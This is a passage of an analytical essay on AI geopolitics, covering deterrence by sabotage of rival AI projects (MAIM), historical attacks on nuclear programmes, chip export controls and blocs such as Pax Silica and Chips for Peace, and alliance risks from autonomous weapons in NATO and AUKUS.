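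The argument that the danger exists anyway is only partly convincing. Suspicion would exist without MAIM, but a policy of attacking on suspicion makes each mistake more harmful. Inspections would help, but states have less reason to accept them at first than any other part of the plan. Abecassis points out that the reasoning is also circular. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but they need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

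Even perfect inspectors would need to know what to look for. AI systems are gradually taking over more of their makers' work, and there is no clear point at which a helpful research assistant becomes a system that does AI research on its own. A state can advance in steps too small to seem worth a war, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Better general programming ability also makes a model better at AI research, so a ban on the dangerous skill would cover many harmless products.

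Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. Laws use words like "reasonable" and people still obey them. Governments can keep discussing what alarms them, and if talking fails, a mild attack will show that the rival has gone too far. Delaney similarly argues that no rule specifies exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever shoot.

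In these examples, everybody knows when a jet has crossed a border or a city has lost its electricity, even if nobody knows what the response will be. With an AI recursion, the rival's act would be uncertain as well as the response. A government that receives a mild attack as a warning may not know which of its projects provoked it.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because outsiders can see factories and data centres more easily than algorithms. But such a line would also hold back useful AI, and governments would have to threaten each other over something both now regard as ordinary business.

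### How long past attacks delayed nuclear programmes

Governments have tried to stop rivals' weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives three examples: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, and American cyberattacks on North Korea. Israel has also bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.

| Attack | Immediate damage | Delay |
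|---|---|---|
| Norwegian commandos at Vemork, 1943 | Destroyed the plant's equipment for making heavy water | A few months, until further attacks |
| Israeli raid on Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Destroyed a reactor before it had started up | Disputed; Iraq never rebuilt it, but expanded other work in secret |
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009 to 2010 | Broke roughly 1,000 centrifuges | Up to two years according to American officials, less according to some outside analysts |
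| Israeli raid on al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Destroyed an unfinished reactor | Permanent so far |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Badly damaged the main enrichment sites | Early estimates from a few months to two years |

Osirak is the most disputed case. Israel's raid destroyed a reactor that could in principle have supplied plutonium for a bomb. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, found that Saddam Hussein's nuclear effort had lacked direction before the raid and became much more determined afterwards. Iraq turned to enriching uranium at sites that foreign inspectors didn't know about. It had still not built a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the work. It is still uncertain whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or hastened one.

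Stuxnet was a computer worm that made Iranian centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. Abecassis notes that it probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the affected centrifuges, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

A leaked American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes of June 2025 had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards said one to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. American forces struck Iran again in 2026. So the 2025 strikes delayed the programme but made it harder to monitor, which would be a serious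 side effect for MAIM.

Only the raid on Syria stopped a programme outright, and it hit a single building in a weak country that had relied on North Korean help. North Korea was the only target state with nuclear weapons, and it has continued to build them.

An AI project would recover from some kinds of damage more easily than a reactor. Engineers save copies of a model as they train it, so after sabotage they can go back to the last good copy. Hackers who tried to destroy the chips would face different makes of equipment in many places, and operators could switch off the power before the damage spread. Replacing a data centre full of ruined chips would take much longer than restoring a model, especially if the saboteur also cut off the supply of new chips. In the wargames that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China sabotage each other and both carry on more slowly, though he says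 these are a limited sample.

The threat can be useless if sabotage only delays the project. In the first row of the table of thresholds, A loses 50 if B sabotages its project. If A can restart and still has an even chance of winning the 100, sabotage leaves it no worse off on average than if it had held back, so no probability of sabotage would deter it.

A delay may be enough for the saboteur, though. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is about six months behind the United States. If China could slow American companies by six months without slowing its own, it would close the gap. Stealing the American model might achieve the same thing with less risk of war. Closing the gap would protect China from American dominance, but it would also leave the two states level in the race, and some of the models of haste and safety predict that competitors take the fewest precautions when they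 are level.

In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. These were the first serious military attacks on large commercial data centres, and they were unrelated to superintelligence. They interrupted online services in the Gulf, and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere. The attacks are evidence that cheap drones can reach such buildings and that a government at war may treat them as targets. They are much weaker evidence about MAIM, because the fighting had already begun and neither Gulf state could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

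### Preventive war to keep a lead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mostly imagine a trailing state attacking a leading one. Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a different view in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which examines three scenarios. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but think a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state trying to keep its monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly.

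Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a later version of their study. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the pressure to attack depends on these variables:

- how large and how sudden a shift in power leaders expect, and how long they expect it to last
- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is coming anyway

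An attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can expect to catch up. Clark points out that governments that take the power of AI seriously may be better at managing it but also readier to go to war over it.

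The one precedent for a monopoly of this kind is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own, but President Truman did not. This fits the view that the absolute risk is low, although for most of those years the American arsenal was too small to guarantee a quick victory.

Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that events will unfold as MAIM predicts. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If it takes such action, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. These three figures are one analyst's judgement,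 and lowering each by 15 percentage points would reduce the combined probability to about 11 percent. If the 25 percent estimate is right, sabotage by a nuclear power is a real possibility, but deterrence of the kind MAIM describes is not the most likely outcome.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that Russia is a particular worry. A country whose AI industry is too weak to catch up might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Russia's nuclear arsenal would make such a war far more dangerous than any attack on Iraq or Iran.

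Researchers at RAND would rather make attacks on AI programmes unattractive than threaten to carry them out. The study that Clark summarises recommends dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that an attack on a few sites could not stop a programme. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes a more resilient AI industry, and compares this to the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr would add a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven advances, and sees little sign so far that Chinese experts fear a sudden defeat.

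If Mazarr is right about the pace, few leaders will ever think an attack worthwhile, and protecting data centres will make it fewer still. If he is wrong, the same protection could let one state carry out a recursion that its rivals could not interrupt without going to war. Under MAIM, a government that moves its data centres underground looks as if it is preparing a bid for dominance. If Chinese intelligence saw the United States doing this in satellite photographs, it would have to judge whether the aim was dominance or only protection against attack.

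## How states form blocs around chips and AI models

A government can also slow a rival's AI programme by refusing to sell it chips, which is less likely to start a war than bombing its data centres. No government can do this alone, because the most advanced chips depend on companies in several countries, and other states could buy chips and pass them on to the rival. The need for cooperation on both problems pushes states towards blocs.

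### Why states ally

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that states balance against power. When one state grows much stronger than the rest, the others arm themselves or join the weaker side, because nothing guarantees that the strongest state will leave them alone. Stephen Walt replied in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats. A powerful state is more threatening if it is nearby, has forces suited to attack, or seems to have aggressive aims. Walt's theory explains why Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States in the Cold War, even though the United States was richer than the Soviet Union.

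Some states join the stronger side instead, to appease it or share its gains. Walt studied 36 alliances in the Middle East and found that this was much rarer than balancing. He expected it mainly from weak states with no useful allies available. A state may also do little and leave others to resist a threat.

| What states tend to do | If an unfriendly state pulls ahead in AI | If their own ally pulls ahead |
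|---|---|---|
| Balance against power (Waltz) | Join its rivals and build their own AI | Loosen the alliance and build their own AI |
| Balance against threat (Walt) | Join its rivals, most urgently if it is near and seems aggressive | Stay, unless the ally begins to threaten them |
| Join the stronger side | Seek good terms with it | Move closer in return for access |
| Leave the cost to others | Let its other rivals pay for resisting it | Rely on the ally's AI and spend little |

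Balancing, or allying against the strongest state, makes sense only while the allies can still match that state. Suppose the leader has 50 units of military power, its main rival has 35, and a middle power has 15. If the middle power joins the rival, the two sides are equal. If AI raises the leader to 150, the other two are far behind even together, and the middle power may do better to seek good terms with the leader. AI capabilities are also harder to combine than armies. Two countries can pool their chips to train one model, but they can't get a first-rate model by combining two second-rate ones.

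The United States leads in AI, and most rich countries have moved closer to it. Waltz's theory that states balance against the strongest power explains this poorly, unless the lead is still too small to frighten them. Walt's theory that states balance against the greatest threat explains it better, since Japan has more to fear from China than from the United States, and Europe has more to fear from Russia.

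### Access as a reward for alignment

A few companies control most of what a country needs to build advanced AI. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) reported that TSMC of Taiwan made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, made the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print them. American companies designed the best chips, owned the largest cloud services and developed the leading models. The United States and its allies accounted for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

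A supplier's control depends on what it provides. A government that lets a friendly state buy chips cannot easily take them back, but a company that rents out computing power can cut off a customer within minutes. A company that offers its model only over the internet can do the same. A country that rents everything is therefore much easier to punish than one with its own data centres.

The supplier's leverage also depends on how good the alternatives are. Suppose American chips are worth 100 to a country and the best Chinese substitute is worth 30. Switching to the substitute would leave the country 70 worse off, so it would give up Chinese business worth up to 70 to keep the American chips. If the substitute improves to 80, the country would give up no more than 20. Threatening to withhold chips gives the targeted countries a reason to invest in the substitute, which can weaken the supplier's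 leverage.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended rewarding the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia with help to build secure data centres. It also recommended safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the United States in computing power.

### CoCom and the controls on chips

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated from 1950 to 1994. No equivalent body exists for AI chips.

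| | CoCom | Controls on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 17 countries by the end: NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia | No common membership; the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan each have their own rules |
| Decisions | Members agreed on shared lists, and any member could block an exception | The United States acts first and presses others to follow |
| Enforcement | Each member used its own laws | The United States also claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology |
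| Leakage | False paperwork, resale through neutral countries, theft | Smuggling, shell companies, and chips rented over the internet |

CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its members often quarrelled. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Several European governments told the companies to go ahead, and President Reagan dropped the attempt after about five months. The most famous breach of the controls came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had lied about the tools to get its export licence.

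Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States can now require a licence for a chip made in Taiwan and sold to China if American software or equipment helped to make it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, added more such rules in December 2024. These rules reduce the need for allies to agree, but they also give allies a reason to remove American parts from their products. The Netherlands and Japan restricted their own exports of chipmaking machines in 2023. In late 2026 American senators were considering a bill to compel them to match American rules, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

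Renting chips remotely is a form of leakage that CoCom hardly had to face. A Soviet shipyard could not use a Japanese machine tool until it arrived, but an engineer in Beijing can train a model on rented chips that stay in Malaysia.

### American controls and their reversals

The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules a year later. The Biden administration then tried to cover the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, applied to chips and to the weights of the most advanced closed models, the numbers that training produces and that a user needs to run them. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) explains that it sorted countries into three groups:

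- a few close allies, which faced almost no restrictions
- countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, which were already barred from buying the chips
- a large group in between, which could buy limited amounts

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are NATO members, but they were in the framework's middle group. Turkel objects in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* that export controls should constrain adversaries, not allies. The Trump administration never enforced the framework.

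The United States has also repeatedly changed its policy on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it allowed them again. That September it extended its controls to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists. In November, as part of a trade truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended this rule for a year. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get licences for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200. Among other conditions, the sale must not use factory capacity needed for American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chip.

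These reversals make it harder to keep a bloc together. The Dutch government blocks some of ASML's sales to China at American request. If the United States then sells China better chips, the Netherlands has lost those sales for a policy that Washington has partly abandoned.

The latest change, on 16 November 2026, tightened the controls with a rule against renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that will give companies from China, Russia or other embargoed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a company would use to train a leading model. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore,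 Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the United States considers likely routes for smuggling. American companies that report their shipments are exempt.

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* notes that renting computing power in Singapore to Chinese companies such as Alibaba had previously been legal. The article predicts a two-tier market in Singapore, with strict licensing for local operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

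Southeast Asian governments have long tried to avoid choosing between the United States and China. Okun and Viterale, in *Snap Insight*, quote an American analyst who says that under the new policy, anyone who wants the best chips "can't have Chinese customers, period". They add that China warned in May 2025 that companies obeying American restrictions on Huawei's chips might break Chinese law. According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Singapore's prime minister has offered to help American officials inspect data centres, although Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls.

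### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led grouping meant to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres for AI. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories. India joined in February, sooner than Bhandari had expected (*India Signs the Pax Silica*, 2026), and the European Union joined in June. Taiwan takes part without having signed, and has endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

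NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints the full declaration. The signatories say they will try to give "trusted partners" access to AI technology. They also want to coordinate the protection of sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". They do not name China or promise anyone a particular number of chips.

Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that the European Commission assured member states that the declaration was "not legally binding" and would not affect the EU's own export controls. The Commission also planned to ask the United States to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without restrictions, which suggests that it did not think signing was enough to secure access.

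Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) argues that leaving could still hurt a member. Members may pay into a proposed $250 million minerals fund and train workers to American standards, and suppliers may come to see countries outside the group as less reliable. The argument is plausible for a small country that depends on one project. But $250 million is very little in an industry where one advanced chip factory can cost more than $10 billion, and membership has so far given little protection.

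An American licensing rule binds anyone who wants American chips, whatever declarations their government has signed. On 15 November 2026, Singapore joined the United States and eight other governments in signing the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The ten governments agreed on which technologies and infrastructure they should protect and planned working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security, but accepted no specific duties. The next day, the United States put Singapore on its list of countries that need chip licences. The Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies are the hardest to replace, did not sign the declaration.

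The membership list gives little indication of why states joined. Japan may be balancing against China, joining the side that leads in AI, or both. Argentina, Chile and Costa Rica, which Start Magazine's *All about Pax Silica* lists among the new members in June, have little to fear from the Chinese army, so they more likely joined in the hope of investment and technology. If so, they might leave for a better offer.

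### China, Russia and the middle powers

China's main offer to other states is technology with fewer conditions. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, so anyone with suitable chips can run them without asking permission. This wins goodwill but gives China little leverage, because it cannot take back a model that someone has downloaded. Supplying chips would give China more leverage, but Chinese chips are scarce. In June 2025 an American official estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. China has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

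Critical minerals give China its strongest leverage over the other bloc. China refines most of the world's rare earths. It also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the suspension was due to end in late November 2026. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule.

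Russia needs Chinese technology much more than China needs Russia's. American officials said that China supplied about 90 percent of Russia's imported microelectronics in 2023. At the end of 2024 President Putin ordered his government and the state-owned bank Sberbank to develop AI cooperation with China, but there is little public evidence of joint military AI. The two countries have no mutual defence treaty. On 19 November 2026 Putin, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration on global security. According to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026), they reached no new agreement on advanced technology. The meeting suggests that these countries are not two blocs preparing for war, though rivals have met before and remained rivals.

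Middle powers have tried to build AI capacity together so that they depend less on the United States or China. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for democracies to cooperate on AI for this reason. The EU has planned up to five "gigafactories", large shared data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Shared computing should be easier to fund than shared defence. Suppose ten countries could build a $20 billion centre that is worth $4 billion to each of them. If they split the cost equally, each pays $2 billion for a net gain of $2 billion. Each would rather let the others pay, but the owners can refuse access to a country that hasn't paid. Shared defence is harder to withhold, because an army that keeps an invader out also protects the countries behind it that didn't pay.

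European data centres would still depend mostly on American chips. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports that the EU expects to buy at least $40 billion worth under its trade agreement with the United States. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* argues that Brussels contradicted itself by joining an American-led group two weeks after announcing plans for technological independence. Joining could also be a sensible hedge, since a European chip industry would take many years to build and Europe needs chips now.

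### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe proposed using control over chips for a different purpose. He modelled "Chips for Peace" on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power. Its members would make three commitments:

1. They would regulate their own most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, and monitor the companies that use the most computing power.
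2. They would share the benefits with poorer members, for example through cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash.
3. They would keep chips, cloud services and dangerous models from states that refuse the first two commitments.

An intergovernmental body would set standards, and members would put them into national law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance, and a state that broke the rules could lose its access to chips. Sharing is meant to compensate poorer states for accepting the restrictions. O'Keefe compares the export controls to a new CoCom, but membership would be open to most states that accept the rules. Pax Silica has the beginnings of the third commitment, but it has no common safety rules and does not require members to share.

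Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Emery-Xu and colleagues' objection that a club of advanced states risks deepening global inequality, as the nuclear regime has. The objection is stronger for chips than for uranium, because a country can generate electricity without enriched uranium but may fall behind in medicine, science and most industries without advanced chips. The club's founders would also decide what counts as safe, and they own the companies that would lose from tighter rules.

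O'Keefe proposes that poorer states help design the benefits from the start. He admits that generous sharing is risky, because a state could accept chips and model weights and then leave the bloc. Renting computing power to that state instead would prevent this but keep it dependent.

China is an even harder case because it could see Chips for Peace as another Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux, in a study Hatz cites, recalls that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, when both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb. O'Keefe leaves open whether Chips for Peace should admit China, but thinks it would be much weaker without China if China learned to make its own advanced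 chips.

### How blocs affect the risk of war

A bloc can prevent a war by pooling its members' strength. If Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands help the United States stay ahead in AI, China has less reason to expect a war to go well. But China may respond by arming against the whole group, including members that would never fight it.

German leaders complained of encirclement after Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, although neither agreement obliged Britain to fight. Pax Silica is not a military alliance either, but many of its members are American allies, and one of them, the Philippines, disputes territory with China. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* suggests that the initiative could alter security in the region.

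Cutting off supplies can be more provocative than forming an alliance. In the summer of 1941 the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile stopped nearly all of Japan's oil imports in response to its expansion in Asia. Japan's reserves would have lasted only about two years, and in December it went to war, partly to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues from such cases that a dependent state is more likely to fight when it expects its trade to be cut off. China needs foreign chips less urgently than Japan needed oil, because the chips it already owns keep working and its factories can make weaker ones. The danger would rise if Chinese leaders came to think that their country was falling behind permanently.

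Taiwan would be a much less valuable conquest than the Dutch oilfields. TSMC's factories depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, so an invader who captured them intact would still struggle to run them. But China could also gain from stopping production. Suppose the United States gets 1,000 new AI chips a month, 90 percent of them from Taiwan, while China gets 100, 20 percent of them from Taiwan. If the factories close, the United States is left with 100 a month and China with 80. The United States would then get only 25 percent more new chips than China, instead of ten times as many, although the chips already installed would preserve some of its lead for years.

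Many people in Taiwan have hoped that the world's need for its chips would protect it from attack, an idea called the "silicon shield". Export controls weaken the shield's restraint on China, because China has less to lose from a halt in production if it cannot buy the best chips anyway. They may strengthen American resolve, since the United States has more to lose. China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, and it would lose far more than chips in a war. Its claim to the island is also decades older than TSMC, founded in 1987, so chips can affect the timing of an attack but are unlikely to be the reason for one.

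Now that TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, a war over Taiwan would do less damage to American AI, and the United States would lose less by staying out of it.

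## How allies draw each other into war or leave each other exposed

Taiwan has reason to worry that the United States will not defend it once Americans can get their chips from Arizona. States that depend on a stronger partner have long feared such abandonment. They also fear entrapment, in which a partner drags them into a war they do not want. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Glenn Snyder (1984) pointed out that reducing one fear tends to increase the other. A state that backs its ally firmly is less likely to lose it, but the ally may take more risks because it counts on help.

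South Korea feared abandonment in 1970, when the Nixon administration announced it would withdraw about 20,000 of the more than 60,000 US troops there. President Park Chung-hee suspected that the rest would follow and started a secret nuclear weapons programme. The United States stopped it partly by threatening the alliance, and in early 1976 South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium.

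During the Korean War, Britain had the opposite fear, that its ally would draw it into a wider war. On 30 November 1950 President Truman told reporters that use of the atomic bomb was under active consideration. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington within days. American bombers were based in eastern England, so if the war spread to the Soviet Union, the Soviets could have bombed Britain. Attlee wanted Truman to promise to consult him, but the public statement after the talks recorded only Truman's desire to keep him informed.

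A state that wants to deter an enemy while restraining an ally has to threaten the enemy with war and the ally with being left to fight alone. Snyder observes that a firm, explicit promise to defend the ally works best for deterrence and a vague one for restraint, so one public statement can rarely do both. Before 1914 Edward Grey understood that Britain's growing closeness to France and Russia alarmed Germany, but he feared losing both partners if he tried to reassure Germany. Snyder thought the problem was milder in the Cold War, when America's allies had no other protector to turn to.

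A firm promise to defend an ally can raise the guarantor's own risk of war if it makes the ally bolder. Suppose, in this invented example, that under a vague promise the ally gets into 2 crises a decade, each crisis has a 10 percent chance of becoming a war, and the guarantor would join half of those wars. The guarantor can expect to fight 0.1 wars a decade. A firm promise cuts the chance of war to 4 percent per crisis but commits the guarantor to joining every war. If the ally still gets into 2 crises a decade, the guarantor's expected number of wars falls to 0.08. If the ally grows bolder and gets into 5, it rises to 0.2.

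### When one navy's weapon fires and the other's holds

In Snyder's account, governments choose how far to back each other. In Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), the independent researcher Burak Oktenli describes how an autonomous weapon could start a crisis before either government has chosen anything. Each ally programs its weapons with its own rules about when to fire, when to ask a person and when to stop. These rules reflect differences in law and public opinion. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, cites a survey in which 72 percent of Germans and 74 percent of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans.

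Suppose that state A, which holds the disputed island, patrols the waters around it with its nuclear-armed ally, C. Both protect their supply ships with armed, uncrewed boats. A's boats may fire at any aircraft that comes within 3 km of a ship and doesn't answer by radio. C's boats must first ask an officer, who needs about two minutes to reply. An unidentified drone approaches at 180 km/h, or 3 km a minute.

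| When | What happens | Who can still consult |
|---|---|---|
| Months before | Each government writes its own rules | Ministers and lawyers, with time to agree on one set |
| The day before | The two navies plan the patrol | Commanders, who can divide the area or adopt the stricter rule |
| 5 minutes before the drone arrives | Radar detects it 15 km away | The two captains, if they have a direct line |
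| 1 minute before | A's boat fires, and C's boat asks its officer and holds | Nobody |
| The next hour | B says the drone was an unarmed survey craft and sinks the boat that fired | Ministers, who can no longer prevent the shot |

C now faces Snyder's dilemma over a shot its own rules would not have allowed. If it backs A, it lets A's software draw it into a confrontation with B. If it doesn't, A will wonder whether it can rely on C. C's lawyers may also disagree about whether the treaty applies. The American treaty with the Philippines, for example, covers an attack on "public vessels", but its drafters in 1951 were not thinking of uncrewed boats.

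The drone could just as easily have carried explosives. C's officer would then have needed two minutes to answer the question but received it only one minute before impact, so holding fire would have let the drone through. If A had relied on C to defend that side of the convoy, A's sailors would have suffered because C waited.

People can refuse to follow an ally into danger. In June 1999, Russian troops reached the airport at Pristina in Kosovo before NATO did, and NATO's American commander, Wesley Clark, ordered the British general Mike Jackson to block the runways. Jackson refused, saying he would not start a third world war. Both men called their capitals, and the order lapsed. C has no such chance to object to what A's boat does in the last minute.

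B can also use such encounters to study the alliance. If it guesses that A's boats fire at some fixed distance under 8 km, it can find that distance to within 1 km in three flights by testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time. It can also learn that C's boats hold their fire, and approach from C's side next time. Oktenli expects China and Russia to probe in this way because they already test allied responses with fishing fleets and aircraft. This is a forecast, as he doesn't cite a case in which allied machines have responded differently from one another.

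He proposes that allies publish standard descriptions of what their weapons may do without human approval, and adopt a common procedure for halting any of them. The first idea conflicts with his own warning, since B could then read what it would otherwise have to learn by losing drones. Sharing the descriptions only among allies would avoid this, but some openness towards B would help, because its captains can keep away from a line only if they know roughly where it is. The common halt procedure seems more clearly useful, though an enemy who stole it could switch off the whole fleet.

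### Sharing data and machines in NATO and AUKUS

Lin-Greenberg expected AI to make alliances harder to run. Members with little AI would be unable to do their share of the work. Allies would struggle to connect their systems and hesitate to share the data those systems need. Faster operations would leave governments less time to agree, particularly if some trusted AI more than others. Enemies could corrupt shared data, forge orders, or spread fake recordings to turn allies against each other. He wrote before any alliance had used much AI, so later events are a fair test of his predictions.

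In the Kosovo air war of 1999, a few NATO members did most of the bombing because the others had too few precision weapons and too little training with them. A similar gap exists for AI, but NATO has narrowed it at its headquarters by buying a shared system. It completed the purchase of a version of Palantir's Maven on 25 March 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that the process took only six months and that nine member countries were already using Maven. The other 23 members' own forces may have nothing similar, and access to Maven at headquarters does not supply those forces with drones.

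NATO's Maven Smart System reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026 and is approved to run on NATO's classified network, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The American officers who run the programme told SIGNAL Media, in *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, that the system has more than 10,000 users. They also said it addresses countries' reluctance to share by letting a country that supplies an image mark it "not for targeting", and the software then keeps that image out of the targeting displays. NATO previously relied on staff to remember such restrictions.

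This is a good answer to the fear that an ally will misuse shared data, but it doesn't make allies share more, and commanders may not realise how much is missing from their display. CEPA finds that NATO's practice lags behind its plans for common data standards, and advises NATO to allow for its members' protectionism.

Allies distrust the supplier as well as each other, which Lin-Greenberg did not foresee. Germany's armed forces have excluded Palantir from the procurement of their defence cloud, according to The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*. France has tested its own system, Arcadia, in exercises in Romania and at home, and says the system meets NATO's standards for connecting allied forces (Euronews, 2026). But The Next Web's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* describes German worries about Arcadia's suppliers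 too. If several members end up with different systems, NATO will need the common standards even more.

AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has gone further by sharing control of machines. In October 2024 its members showed that they could control each other's uncrewed systems remotely, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners make waves acoustic communication testing* (2025). In July 2025 operators in Australia, more than 10,000 miles from the vessel's home port, took control of Excalibur, a 12-metre uncrewed British submarine, while it was in British waters and then handed control back, according to the Royal Navy (2025).

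The AUKUS partners' aims for 2026 include shared command software and a common approach to autonomy, according to Naval Today's *AUKUS partners to turbocharge development of robotic, autonomous systems in 2026* (2026). On 13 September, Excalibur launched an inert torpedo that the United States and Australia had developed (Rafidiarimanda, *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, 2026). The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* reports that new undersea sensors should be available to all three fleets from 2027.

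These were planned trials with a few vehicles, but they suggest that allies can solve the technical problem of steering each other's machines. None of the partners has said publicly whose rules would apply if an Australian operator were steering a British submarine carrying a live torpedo, and an Australian minister might be willing to fire when a British one was not.

NATO has faced shrinking decision times before. Until 1978, its analysts thought the Warsaw Pact would need 30 days to prepare an attack, which would give allied governments about a week to decide what to do. Soviet modernisation cut the preparation time to 14 days and the decision time to 4. NATO responded by letting senior commanders order some defensive measures without political approval and by practising alerts more often.

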